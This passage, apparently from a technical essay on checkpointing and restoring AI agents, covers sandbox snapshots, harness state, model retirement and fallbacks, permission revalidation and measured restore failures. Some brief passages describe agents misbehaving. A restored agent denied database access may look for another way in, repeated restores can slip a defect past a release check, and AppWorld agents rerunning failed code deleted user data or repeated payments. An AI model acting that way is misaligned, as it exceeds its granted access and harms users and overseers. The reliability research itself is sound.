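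This applies the idea behind Nerode equivalence, that two states are the same if they respond identically to any further inputs, but it tries only one sequence of inputs. If the restored server can display the checkout page but not the shopping cart, a replay that never opens the cart will still succeed. Crab's 100% in the main evaluation has the same limitation, since it shows that the recorded commands had what they needed to pass the benchmark's tests, but a live agent could have run different commands.

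An operator can also look for gaps before the model can repair them. When she takes the snapshot, she records the running processes, their environment variables, the open ports and a hash of each file. After the restore, she compares the sandbox with this record before the harness first calls the model. In the web-shop example, she would find the server and PAYMENT_MODE missing. The comparison doesn't show whether a difference matters, but she can test that with a restore trial.

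### Finding out what a command changed

The operator could avoid most of these problems by saving all files and processes after every turn, but this can slow the agent down a lot. The median turn in Wu, Chang and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs took only 3.34 seconds. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, full saves after every turn made Claude Code's tasks take 3.78 times as long, which was slower than starting over after a crash.

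Most of that work is unnecessary. Wu, Chang and colleagues report that over 75% of turns changed nothing needed for recovery, for example because the agent was only reading a file. The share of turns that Crab could skip ranged from 70% for iFlow-cli to 87% for Claude Code.

The tool's name is rarely enough to determine which turns to save. In the Terminal-Bench runs, 60.4% of tool calls used a single tool that runs shell commands. A command such as "python fix.py" might print a line of text, rewrite a hundred files or start a server. The command's wording doesn't help much either. Of 12,483 shell commands, only 5.3% included a symbol that redirects input or output, and 1.0% explicitly started a program in the background.

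DeltaBox has an optional setting that decides from a command's text whether to take a normal snapshot. It skips the normal snapshot only if every part of the command is on a list of programs that just read data, such as grep and cat, and none of the output goes to a file. If a command that passes this check does change a file, DeltaBox still saves the file layer.

Crab instead monitors the operating system. A program has to go through the kernel to create, write, rename or delete a file, whatever the program's language or name. Crab records these requests with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. It also checks whether processes have started or ended, and which parts of memory the surviving ones have changed.

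At the end of each turn, Crab checks which changes to files and processes remain. It can ignore a process that started and ended within the turn, but not a background server that is still running. It then saves the files, the processes, both or neither, mostly while the agent waits for the model. Even with one crash per task, runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs without crashes or snapshots.

Wu, Chang and colleagues checked this against 2,063 hand-labeled turns. Crab missed none of the 575 turns that changed files or the 99 that changed processes. With only 99 process changes, the result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3% for such changes. Crab wrongly reported a file change in 2.3% of the turns without one, which adds an extra file snapshot but doesn't harm the restore.

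When the harness runs inside the sandbox, Crab leaves it out of this tracking because its memory changes on almost every turn. After a restore, the harness may be a few turns behind the files. For example, if the file already contains a "b" that the harness appended after its restored state was saved, the harness would send the same request to the model again and append a second "b". Crab prevents this by detecting the repeated request and answering from its stored history, without running the command again, until the harness catches up with the files.

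### A declared boundary in Inspect

Operators can also decide in advance what to save and accept the loss of everything else. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating AI models and agents, takes this approach so that an evaluation lasting hours or days can survive a crash. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, each checkpoint contains:

- the values that the agent's author has registered, such as the message history and the state of compaction
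- selected folders in the sandbox, which by default means only the user's home folder
- Inspect's own stored data and history of events for the task

Inspect saves only selected folders from the sandbox, and it leaves out any folder named .cache inside them. It does not save running processes, open connections or the contents of RAM. To resume, Inspect creates a fresh sandbox, runs its setup script and copies the saved folders into it.

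If the web-shop agent ran in Inspect with its memory file in the home folder and the project in /workspace, the default settings would save the note about the payment test but lose the repaired checkout page. The operator could add /workspace to the list of folders to save, but her list would replace the default, so she would have to include the home folder too. A library in a system folder would be missing after the restore unless the sandbox's image or setup script provided it. The server would be gone in any case, and UK AISI leaves the agent to handle that.

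A custom agent's code has to register its variables with the function cp.track. Suppose the web-shop harness stops the agent after three failed attempts to run the tests and keeps the count in a variable. If that variable isn't registered, the count restarts at zero after a crash, and the agent gets three more attempts. Inspect's built-in agents support checkpointing without this extra work. Inspect restores the running totals for the whole task, such as tokens, cost and time, but not limits that apply only to part of it.

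By default, Inspect takes a checkpoint after every 500,000 tokens, at the end of the current turn. A long command delays the checkpoint until it finishes, so a crash can destroy more work than the operator would expect from the interval. If a save fails, Inspect logs a warning and continues, unless the operator has limited the number of consecutive failures. The operator may therefore have to restore an older checkpoint than expected.

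Inspect is stricter when it restores, and refuses to resume if the list of folders has changed since the checkpoint or if a saved folder contains certain special files, such as a program that runs with its owner's permissions. An agent could make its own run impossible to resume by creating such a file, but the operator would get an error that names the file rather than an incomplete sandbox that looks complete.

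Analysts should look at resumed runs separately, because those agents may have spent steps restarting servers or reinstalling software. Inspect makes this possible by labeling the events from before the crash as a prior run. By default, it deletes the checkpoints once the evaluation succeeds, so anyone who wants to rerun part of the evaluation later needs to set Inspect to keep them beforehand.

### Requiring the agent to leave less in memory

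Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, reduce what a snapshot needs by restricting what the agent may rely on. Many sandboxes sit idle while the model works, but still occupy memory. TenonAgent, a system for running many agents on one machine, can shut down an idle sandbox and rebuild it when the agent is ready for its next action. It never saves process memory, so it requires the following before it shuts a sandbox down:

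- The conversation and the record of progress are outside the sandbox.
- No later action relies on a background process, an open connection, a shell session or data in a running program's memory.
- All the changes that later actions need are in designated folders.
- The current command and every process it started have ended.

If the sandbox fails any of these checks, TenonAgent leaves it running. It also leaves the sandbox running if an error occurs while copying files or writing the recovery record. Inspect would take a checkpoint of the same sandbox and lose its background processes on restore.

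The web-shop agent's server breaks the second rule at step 15, so TenonAgent would keep that sandbox in memory as long as the agent needed the server. To follow the rule, the agent could write a script that starts the server with PAYMENT_MODE set to "test", loads the page and stops the server. Each test would take longer, but the setting would be in a file, where an ordinary file snapshot would save it and a person could read it.

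Other kinds of work are harder to adapt. An agent stepping through a program in a debugger, or one that has spent an hour loading data into memory, would have to repeat that work after every shutdown. TenonAgent would instead keep such a sandbox running, which preserves the agent's state but frees no memory.

In tests of TenonAgent, all tasks finished even when their combined peak memory use was up to 8.6 times the machine's memory. Most of these tests replayed recorded commands and counted timeouts and out-of-memory failures, so they provide little evidence about whether a live model would behave the same in a rebuilt sandbox. A restore trial could compare an agent whose sandbox TenonAgent rebuilds after each action with one whose sandbox keeps running.

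## The weights, the serving settings and the harness

The context, the memory stores and the sandbox all change while an agent works, but the weights normally don't, because anything the agent learns during a job goes into its context or its files. An operator can therefore save the weights by reference, recording the model's name instead of the weights themselves. This saves a lot of space, since a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, 500,000 times as much as a context of 100,000 tokens. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic usually have no other option, because they can't download the weights.

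A reference is enough if it still leads to the same weights when someone uses it. With W(name, t) for the weights that a name leads to at time t, the snapshot relies on

W(name, time of restore) = W(name, time of snapshot)

A company that runs an open-weight model can compare hashes of the weight files to check that a restored agent uses the same weights, but a customer who sends requests to a provider has to rely on the provider's naming policy.

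### When a name leads to other weights or to none

A snapshot should contain the most specific model name available, because some names are aliases that the provider can redirect to a newer version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 always identifies one fixed version. The two names have the same form, but since the 4.6 generation Anthropic has given every update a new name. OpenAI also offers fixed versions. GPT-5 had both a short name and a dated one, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only the undated name gpt-6-astra.

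Even a fixed name stops working when the provider retires the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before requests to a publicly released model start to fail. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, exactly 60 days later. If the web-shop company had run its agent on Opus 4.5 in early November and started an investigation three months later, the model would have been gone, although Anthropic had not yet announced the retirement when the job ran. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud set their own retirement dates, so the model may remain available longer there.

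OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three for specialized variants, but preview models can be retired with about two weeks' notice. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes to make old models available again at some point but has not promised to. A customer's snapshot may therefore refer to weights that still exist but that the customer cannot run.

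A name can also identify only part of the weights. Companies often adapt a model to their own work by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the server combines with the original ones. In a common design, the server replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With B at 4,096 × 16 and A at 16 × 4,096, the adapter adds only 131,072, less than 1%. Those few numbers can still change the agent's habits, and a restore that leaves them out produces no error, because the base model works without them. The snapshot has to identify both.

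OpenAI shuts down the fine-tuned models it hosts when it shuts down their base models. Retraining one may not be possible, because OpenAI will stop accepting new training jobs from its remaining fine-tuning customers on January 6, 2027.

Continued training causes a similar problem for a company that trains its own agent. If the training program keeps overwriting a file called "latest", a snapshot taken on Monday that refers to this file will load different weights on Tuesday. The company needs to keep a separate copy of the weights from each training step it might restore an agent from. Resetting the context and files doesn't undo training, so an agent trained while it had access to an unsanctioned channel could keep habits it learned there.

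### When another model answers

The model that answers a request isn't always the one the harness specified. After releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, OpenAI used automated monitors to detect traffic that looked like high-risk cyber activity and route it to GPT-5.2, a less cyber-capable model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

Many of Anthropic's newer models have safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how a customer can have another Claude model answer instead. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, recorded Claude Fable 5 falling back to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

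Suppose the web-shop agent runs on Fable 5, and at step 38 a classifier mistakes its work with test card numbers for an attack. Opus 4.8 answers that request instead. Opus 4.8 can't read Fable 5's encrypted reasoning, so the API drops it, and the fallback changes both the weights and the input. For about an hour, the API sends the conversation's later requests straight to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's server keeps the record of this decision, which contains only a hash of the conversation so far and the name of the model.

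The harness's settings still name Fable 5. If the company saves these settings at step 40 and restores the agent the next day, the next request goes to Fable 5. Without the interruption, the agent would probably have continued on Opus 4.8. The operator can reproduce that behavior only by requesting Opus 4.8 by name.

Where the switch to a fallback model is recorded depends on the software. Anthropic's SDK can handle fallbacks on the customer's machine. An object in the harness's memory then stores the name of the model that answered, so the snapshot has to include that object. In the Claude app, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back.

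Every response includes the name of the model that produced it, so customers can record the model for each call. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect does this automatically. Inspect logs both the requested model and the one that answered, and its totals for a task include calls by subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of the work. An investigator who looked only at the configuration would attribute step 38 to the wrong model.

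### Settings that change the output

The same weights can behave differently depending on how the server runs them. Before the software picks a token, it converts the model's score z for each candidate into a probability, using the temperature T:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Suppose that at temperature 1 the web-shop agent's next token has a 90% chance of leading it to run the payment test and a 10% chance of leading it to skip the test, which is odds of 9 to 1. Sampling at temperature T raises those odds to the power 1/T. At temperature 2 the odds fall to 3 to 1, and the agent skips the test 25% of the time. At temperature 0.5 they rise to 81 to 1, and it skips the test about 1.2% of the time.

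Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the software picks one. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.8, the agent in this example would never skip the test, so a safety reviewer who restored it with that setting would not see the behavior no matter how many times they ran it.

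Anthropic removed all three settings from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and requests that include them now fail. Under earlier versions of the API, Claude 4.7 and later models already rejected any value other than the default. A harness that restores an old snapshot with temperature 0 may have to delete the setting before the request works, and the agent then runs under whatever sampling rule Anthropic uses.

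That rule can change. Anthropic updates the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic around a model, though it doesn't change the weights or configuration behind a fixed model name. It says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior and are the most likely explanation when a stable model starts to act differently.

| Setting | How it changes the output | What a customer of a hosted model can record |
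|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Changes how often unlikely tokens occur | The requested value, if the API accepts one |
| Reasoning effort | Changes how much the model reasons before it acts | The requested value |
| Output limit | Can cut a reply short | The requested value |
| Numerical precision | Slightly changes the scores | Only what the provider publishes |
| Provider's filters | Can block a request or pass it to another model | The refusal and the model that answered, but not the classifier's version |
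| Customer's own filters | Can remove text before the model reads it | Everything |

Numerical precision is how finely the server stores the weights and calculates with them. A server can quantize weights as well as caches, for instance by rounding each weight to the nearest sixteenth, so that 0.137 becomes 0.125. The rounded model has the same name but computes a slightly different function. A company that runs its own server can record the precision, the software version and the type of processor, but it still can't expect identical output from every run, because results also vary with the server's load.

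An operator can get some warning of changes she can't see. When she takes the snapshot, she runs a few dozen test prompts many times each and saves how often each answer appears. She repeats the test before a restore. A clear difference means something has changed, though she won't know whether it was the precision, the classifier or the sampling rule. She will miss small changes unless she runs each prompt a very large number of times.

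### What the harness has to remember

The harness has state of its own, much of which the model never reads. Suppose that at step 40 of the web-shop job:

- The model has requested a command that updates the live shop, and the harness is waiting for the owner to approve it.
- Two of the three permitted attempts to run the full test suite have failed.
- The agent has spent $6 of its $10 budget.
- A subagent is testing the shopping cart.
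- A scheduled job will rerun the tests at 2 a.m.

Restoring from the transcript alone could go wrong at each of these points. The harness might drop the waiting command or run it without approval. The agent would get three new attempts and another $10. The subagent might be lost or start over. The scheduled job is usually stored in the operating system's scheduler or a cloud service, so it might run even if the restore returns the agent to a point before it created the job.

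Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents in Python or TypeScript, has an experimental module, *strands.experimental.checkpoint.checkpoint*, that records the harness's place in the loop. It distinguishes two positions in each cycle. At "after_model", the model has replied but the harness hasn't run the tools it requested. At "after_tools", the tools have run and the next model call is due. Without this record, the harness could run the same command twice after a crash.

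The feature resets usage metrics to zero on every resume, so the developer has to add them up. If the web shop's budget limit relied on these metrics, an agent that had spent $6 before a crash could spend $10 more. The retry count in Inspect can restart in the same way when nobody has registered the variable. Code that counts calls to the agent overcounts, because every resume counts as another call.

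Strands Agents' *strands.session.snapshot_session_manager* describes a tool that can keep a series of permanent snapshots for a single agent but only the latest one for a team of agents. An operator can therefore use it to resume a team after a crash, but not to return the team to an earlier point. In Python, when a filter removes text from a user's message, the tool immediately overwrites the latest snapshot with one that contains the edited message. The restored agent then reads what the original would have read, but an investigator can no longer see in that snapshot what the user wrote.

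Some platforms handle all the saving and restoring themselves. Temporal, a system for running long jobs that must survive crashes, disables Strands snapshots in its own version of the agent because it already keeps a more detailed history of events.

### What a Strands snapshot includes

For a Strands snapshot, developers usually choose the "session" preset, which selects the most common fields. The preset differs between the two programming languages, according to Strands Agents' *Snapshots*.

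| Field | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Saved | Saved |
| The agent's stored values | Saved | Saved |
| State of the component that manages the conversation's length | Saved | No such field |
| Interruptions that wait for a person | Saved | Saved |
| Provider state, such as a response identifier | Saved | Saved |
| System prompt | Omitted | Saved |

When a field is missing from the snapshot, the restored agent keeps that field's current value. Suppose the company takes a snapshot on Monday, adds the rule "never skip a payment test" to the system prompt that evening, and restores the snapshot on Tuesday. In Python, the restored agent has Monday's messages and the prompt with the new rule. In TypeScript, it gets Monday's prompt back, without the rule. An investigator reproducing Monday's agent needs the TypeScript behavior, while an operator who wants to resume the job safely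 needs the Python behavior. Developers can get either result in both languages by adding the system prompt to the snapshot or excluding it.

The defaults have also changed. An earlier version of the same Strands Agents page listed no field for provider state in Python, so a snapshot from that time could lack the identifier for a conversation on the provider's server. The examples on both versions of the page give the format version as 1.0, so an operator can't tell from that number alone which fields to expect. She should check the fields themselves and record the software version.

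A Strands snapshot has no field for the model's name, the tool definitions, the budget or the scheduled jobs. Developers can save them in a separate area for application data, which Strands doesn't read or change. A snapshot can therefore load without an error into an agent that uses a different model and different tools.

References to prompts can fail like references to weights. OpenAI let developers store reusable prompts on its servers, but scheduled the feature to shut down on November 30, 2026, and advised developers to move the text into their own code. A snapshot that saved only a prompt's identifier would be missing its system prompt after that date.

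### State that should not come back as it was

So far, the aim has been to bring back as much of the agent as possible. For permissions and approvals, an exact copy can be dangerous. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system that treats each agent like a process in an operating system and keeps what an agent can request separate from what it may do. Its checkpoints include the agent's messages, memory, tools, pending actions and permissions. If someone forks the agent, which means starting a new one from a checkpoint, the system makes these changes:

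1. It discards the actions that the model had requested but that were still pending.
2. It removes permissions that someone has since revoked or that have expired.
3. It removes permissions that were valid for only a limited number of uses.
4. It takes the new agent's budget out of what its parent currently has available.

The new agent's permissions then satisfy

permissions after the fork ⊆ saved permissions ∩ current permissions

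Each change prevents a specific problem. Suppose the owner gave the web-shop agent permission on Monday to send one email to the administrator, and the company forks the agent ten times on Tuesday to try different repairs. If the forks were exact copies, they could send ten emails, spend ten budgets of $10 each, and run the pending update to the live shop ten times. If the owner had withdrawn the agent's access to the customer database on Monday night, restoring the old snapshot would give that access back.

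Approvals go through a similar check when a paused agent continues. In Zhang's system, an approval applies to a particular agent, resource and set of arguments, and the system rechecks all three before acting. For example, an owner's approval of an email about a new database column doesn't cover an email that asks for a password.

Zhang tested the whole system on 33 tasks, and it completed all of them. None of the 119 effects checked was unauthorized, and 119 checks for wrongly denied actions found none. With so few cases, the true rate of unauthorized effects could be as high as about 2.5%. The totals also cover far more than forks, so they are weak evidence of how well forking works.

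An investigator who wants to find out why the agent emailed the administrator on Monday should instead restore Monday's permissions, including the ones the owner has since revoked. An agent without permission to send mail would get an error where the original got "message delivered", and everything after that could differ. She can make the exact copy harmless by connecting it to a dummy mailbox and a test database.

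| Harness state | For an investigation | To resume the job |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | As they were, with dummy services | Only those that are still valid |
| One-time approval | As it was | Check it again, or ask again if there are several copies |
| Pending command | As it was | Check whether it has already run |
| Budget and retry count | As they were | Carry over what the agent has used |
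| Scheduled job | As it was, with dummy services | Compare with the current schedule |

Revalidation sometimes makes a resumed agent more faithful to the original. If the original had kept running until Tuesday, it would also have lost access to the customer database on Monday night. The owner's decision is one of the agent's future inputs, like the entries that other agents add to a shared memory store. However, the original would still have had its one-time permission to send an email. Removing that permission from the forks means they can't do something the original could, which the company accepts to avoid duplicate emails.

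The saved context may not match the new permissions. If the context still contains "the owner approved access to the customer database", the restored agent may try the database, get an error and look for another way in. The harness could add a message that lists the current permissions, though an investigator would have to leave that message out.

### Are the weights the agent?

Some people would object to much of this that the weights are the agent and everything else is input. This view has some merit. The weights contain what the model learned in training, including its skills and general tendencies, and the same weights can serve thousands of jobs at once. Mathematically, the model is a function determined by the weights, and the context is its input.

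Two copies of the web-shop agent with the same weights can behave differently if one has the note about the payment test and permission to update the live shop, and the other has neither. In the invented restore trial from the first section, the agent skipped the test in 30% of runs with the note and 12% without it. The same command also changes the live shop when the copy with permission runs it, but returns an error when the other copy does.

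Under the definition in the first section, an agent's state includes whatever remains of its past and still affects its future, even if it reaches the model as input on the next call. The note is therefore part of the state, since the agent wrote it at step 9 and it affects what the agent does next. Different inputs do lead to different outputs, but if that were a reason to leave inputs out of the state, the name of the model would be a complete snapshot of every agent that runs on it. No one could use that name alone to resume repairing a web shop or answering a lawyer's mail.

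In the reverse test, several models receive the same saved context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which models had to keep to their goals in a simulation with a change of goal after 16 steps. Most of the newer models hardly drifted in the basic version, but most drifted after the researchers gave them a pre-filled history that already contained the change. Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode stayed on the goal throughout.

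So the history changed how the same weights behaved, and its effect differed between models. The averages come from only five runs each, and the models are from different companies, so the experiment doesn't show how much two successive versions of one model would differ. It does show that an operator who replaces a retired model can't assume the saved context will keep the agent on course.

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested conversations in which one model began and another took over from the saved text. It compared these with conversations that the second model handled from the start, so the same weights produced the final answer in both cases. On tests of question answering and instruction following, results differed significantly even when the second model took over only for the last turn. Some switches improved the results. The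 researchers attribute the differences to patterns that the first model had established in the conversation, such as its formatting and how it tracked the user's constraints.

Developers can use saved contexts to isolate the effect of new weights. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how to do this before releasing a model:

1. Sample conversations from the model currently in service, and cut each one off after a user's message.
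2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior and estimate how common each kind is.
4. If the new model is released, repeat the measurements on its own conversations and compare them with the estimates.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) treats the weights as what is being tested, which suits a decision about whether to release them. But the old model wrote the assistant's side of the sampled conversations, and the switching experiment suggests that this can affect the new model's replies. The measurements after release help detect such errors.

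It usually isn't possible to say how much of an agent's behavior comes from its weights and how much from its saved state. In another invented trial, the note about the payment test raises the rate of skipped tests from 12% to 30% with one model and from 9% to 10% with its successor. The two models differ by 3 percentage points without the note and by 20 with it. A reviewer who compared them in an empty context would conclude that they were almost equally careful.

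## Whether the saved parts fit together and match the outside world

An operator can save every part of an agent correctly and still restore parts that contradict each other. Suppose that at step 46 the web-shop agent corrects a rounding error in the checkout total, and at step 47 it runs the tests, which pass. The company then restores the context from step 47 and the project files from step 45. The context contains "tests passed", but the code still has the error, and the agent may release it without testing it again.

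### Consistent cuts

Computer scientists met this problem when recording the state of programs that run on several machines at once. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) compares the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. One photograph can't cover the whole sky, the photographers can't all press the shutter at the same instant, and the birds keep moving, but the combined picture should still show a sky that could have existed.

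In their simplest example, two processes pass a single object back and forth, so the real system can never contain two objects or none. If the recorder saves the first process while that process holds the object, and saves the connection a moment later, when the object is in transit, the record contains two objects. If the recorder saves the connection while it is still empty, and saves the first process after the object has been sent, the record contains none.

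A cut picks one point in each component's history and so divides all events into past and future. Kshemkalyani and Singhal (2008), in *Global State and Snapshot Recording Algorithms*, give the conditions for a consistent one. If the sender's saved state includes sending a message, the snapshot must show that message either as received or as still in transit, but not both. If the sender's saved state doesn't include sending it, the message must not appear anywhere. It follows that if a saved part reflects an event, the saved parts must also reflect that event's causes. With H for all the events that the saved parts reflect,

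if b is in H, and a is a cause of b, then a is in H

In an agent, the messages between the context and the sandbox are commands and their results.

| Context restored from | Files restored from | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| After the tests passed | After the fix | Yes |
| After the tests passed | Before the fix | No, because the fix caused the test result |
| Before the model requested the fix | After the fix | No, because the request caused the fix |
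| Between the request for the fix and its result | Before the fix | Yes, if the snapshot records the command as still to run |

The parts can be saved at different times. In Chandy and Lamport's method, a process saves its own state and then sends a marker along each outgoing connection before it sends anything else. A process that receives a marker and hasn't yet saved its state immediately does the same. Any message that arrives on a connection after the receiver has saved its state but before that connection's marker counts as in transit.

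The resulting snapshot may show a combination of states that never existed at any one time. Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could still have reached that combination from its state when the recording started, and could have gone on from it to its state when the recording ended. So the web-shop company could save its main agent at 10:00 and a subagent at 10:01, provided that nothing the main agent did during that minute had reached the subagent.

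This method needs every component to save its state when a marker arrives. Mail servers and banks won't do that for a customer's agent, so a consistent cut can cover only the parts the operator controls.

Some agent systems save the parts of a snapshot as a matched set. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a tool that records the project's files in a separate Git repository after each step. The tool pairs each version of the files with the context of the model call that follows, and an agent can return only to these pairs. *Reliability-aware AI Agent Execution in Collaborative Edge Computing* (2026) describes a system that saves the context, tool results, files and software versions together. A new checkpoint becomes usable only after the system has validated every part. Until then, the previous complete checkpoint stays valid, so a crash during a save can't leave a mixture of old and new parts.

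### What a restore combines

Wu, Li and colleagues based the model in *Safe to Resume?* on Chandy and Lamport's, with the addition of an outside world that doesn't go back when the agent does. In slightly simplified notation, a restore produces

X = ( sᵢ(kᵢ) for each part i in K;  ρⱼ for each part j not in K;  W(t) )

- X is the complete situation from which the agent resumes.
- K is the set of parts inside the recovery boundary. A part can be the conversation, the project's files, a subagent or a running tool.
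- sᵢ(kᵢ) is the saved state of part i after its kᵢ-th change. The numbers kᵢ can differ because the parts change at different rates.
- ρⱼ is the state in which part j ends up, although the snapshot doesn't cover it.
- W(t) is the outside world at the time t of the restore, not at the time of the save.

The model keeps W separate from the uncovered parts of the agent's own system, which the operator could have saved.

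Suppose the company notices a mistake at step 50 and restores only the project's files, to step 45. The agent then resumes with files from step 45 and a context from step 50, while the administrator's mailbox holds whatever has arrived by now. If a crash has also restarted the web server, the server is back in its initial state, and the four parts date from four different times.

The five systems the paper studies in detail differ in when they save and in whether they restore the framework's records, the workspace or a virtual machine.

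| System | What it mainly restores | When it saves |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework state | After each superstep, a group of operations scheduled together |
| CrewAI | Framework state | By default, when a task is complete |
| Cline | Workspace | After it changes files or runs terminal commands |
| Hermes | Workspace | Before it changes files or runs a command that it recognizes as destructive |
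| E2B | Virtual machine | When the developer's program requests it |

The timing determines what happens twice. LangGraph, for instance, runs everything after the chosen superstep again, including the model calls and the tools.

### Five ways a correct restore can go wrong

Wu, Li and colleagues identify five failures that can occur even when the snapshot is undamaged and the restore works as designed.

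The snapshot may lack internal state that the agent needs. In one of the paper's examples, an agent checks a deployment manifest, a file that specifies what to install on the live servers, and the framework records that the file is valid. The snapshot includes this record but not the file. After a crash, the machine rebuilds the file from its original template, and the agent deploys this unchecked version. An omitted part can also be newer than the snapshot, as when a server keeps running through the restore and retains data written after the snapshot was taken.

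A snapshot may also contain all the necessary parts but from different moments, as with the test result and the unrepaired code. Saving more parts reduces the risk of missing state, but it makes a mismatch more likely unless the tool also saves and restores the parts together. A mismatch can occur in Cline when the user restores only the files or only the task history, and in Hermes when the chosen version of the files is more than one turn old. Restoring a memory store to a different time from the context causes the same problem.

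Even a consistent snapshot can be out of date. Suppose an agent draws up a list of current employees who should receive confidential documents, and one of them leaves the company before the restore. The restored agent may send him the next document. Wu, Li and colleagues write Γ(s, W) = 1 when the assumptions in a saved state s hold in the outside world W, and 0 when they don't. Here,

Γ(s, W at the save) = 1, but Γ(s, W at the restore) = 0

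A more complete snapshot wouldn't help, because the list was correct when the agent saved it. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about plans whose assumptions have become outdated, and concludes that something has to decide whether the restored state is still suitable for use. An uninterrupted agent could also act on an old list, but after a restore the list can be days old when the agent uses it.

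A snapshot can be faithful even if running the same step again produces a different outcome. The difference becomes a problem when a decision about the first outcome is applied to the second, for example when the owner has approved one repair and the restored agent writes another. Repeated restores can also weaken a safeguard. Suppose a release check runs a random selection of tests, and the selection misses a certain defect 20% of the time. If the operator restores the agent after each failure and lets it try again, the chance that the defect gets through within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

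Finally, the agent may lose its record of something it did in the outside world. In the paper's example, an agent asks a cloud service for a new access credential and crashes before recording the credential's identifier. The restored agent asks again and gets a second credential. It manages only the second from then on, while the first stays valid and nobody keeps track of it. Repeating a payment or an email is harmful in itself.

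### How often the failures occurred

To measure these failures, Wu, Li and colleagues took 241 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, which covers work in a command line, in databases and in a simulated household. They ran all 347 tasks in each of the five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions, with DeepSeek-v4 as the agent's model. Language-model agents then reconstructed which events depended on which states and applied a rule for each failure to find candidates. To confirm a candidate, the researchers' program restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per execution using the system's own mechanism and reran the later steps where necessary.

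The table gives the share of executions in which each failure occurred, calculated from the paper's counts for the two benchmarks together.

| System | Missing internal state | Parts from different moments | Changed outside world | Different outcome | Lost record of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
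| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

E2B had neither of the first two failures because it briefly pauses the whole virtual machine and saves its files and memory together, so nothing within the machine is missing and everything comes from the same moment. The other three failures remained because the pause doesn't affect remote services and the model still samples its tokens at random after the restore. The result for the first two failures also wouldn't apply to the web-shop agent, whose harness runs outside the virtual machine.

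LangGraph and CrewAI had no mismatched parts, but this is less reassuring because they don't save the project's files. They save their own records at a common boundary, so those records agree with each other. Hermes and Cline do save the files, and had trouble keeping them in sync with the conversation.

Much of the 67.7% rate of different outcomes may be ordinary variation that the uninterrupted agent would also have shown. The researchers ran the later steps three times and counted a failure if a difference mattered for security. Their analyzer, itself a language model, applied a broad standard, marking a state or output as relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its result.

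The researchers also labeled every case by hand. By those labels, 98.7% of the failures their method reported were real, and it missed very few. This supports the counts, but it doesn't justify how broad the definitions behind them are.

Restoring from a random checkpoint could bias the rates in either direction. The agent had already finished the task before the restore, so on average it had done a lot of work since the checkpoint. An operator recovering from a crash would normally use the latest checkpoint, which leaves less time for anything to diverge. But only one checkpoint was tested per execution, and some of the others may have failed where the chosen one didn't.

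The 2.3% for lost effects is low mainly because few of the tasks involve payments, messages or other lasting changes to an outside service. An agent that handles mail all day could have a much higher rate.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines tasks where such changes are common. In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for shopping, mail and payments, agents write blocks of code that make several changes in a row. If the third call fails, the first two have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the block and runs it again. In 30 of the 143 such cases that the researchers could judge, the agent then did something harmful, and the damage remained at the end of every one of those runs. Weighted to represent all the recorded failures, the rate is 24.6%, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 34%.

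Nobody restored a snapshot in these runs. The agents still had their full context, including the error message, so a missing record can't explain all the harm. In 20 of the 30 cases the agent repeated an earlier effect, in four it deleted a user's data, and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A search for repeated calls would miss most of the deletions and new mistakes. More than half of the 143 cases came from a single setup with one small model, and few came from models released in 2026, so current agents may do better.

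### Words such as "now"

An agent's context can depend on the outside world through ordinary words such as "now," whose meaning changes with time. Suppose the context at step 40 includes the sentence "The database backup finished an hour ago, so it is safe to change the table now." If the company restores the agent three days later, the sentence is still there, but that backup is three days old. An agent that doesn't check the date could change the table without a recent backup.

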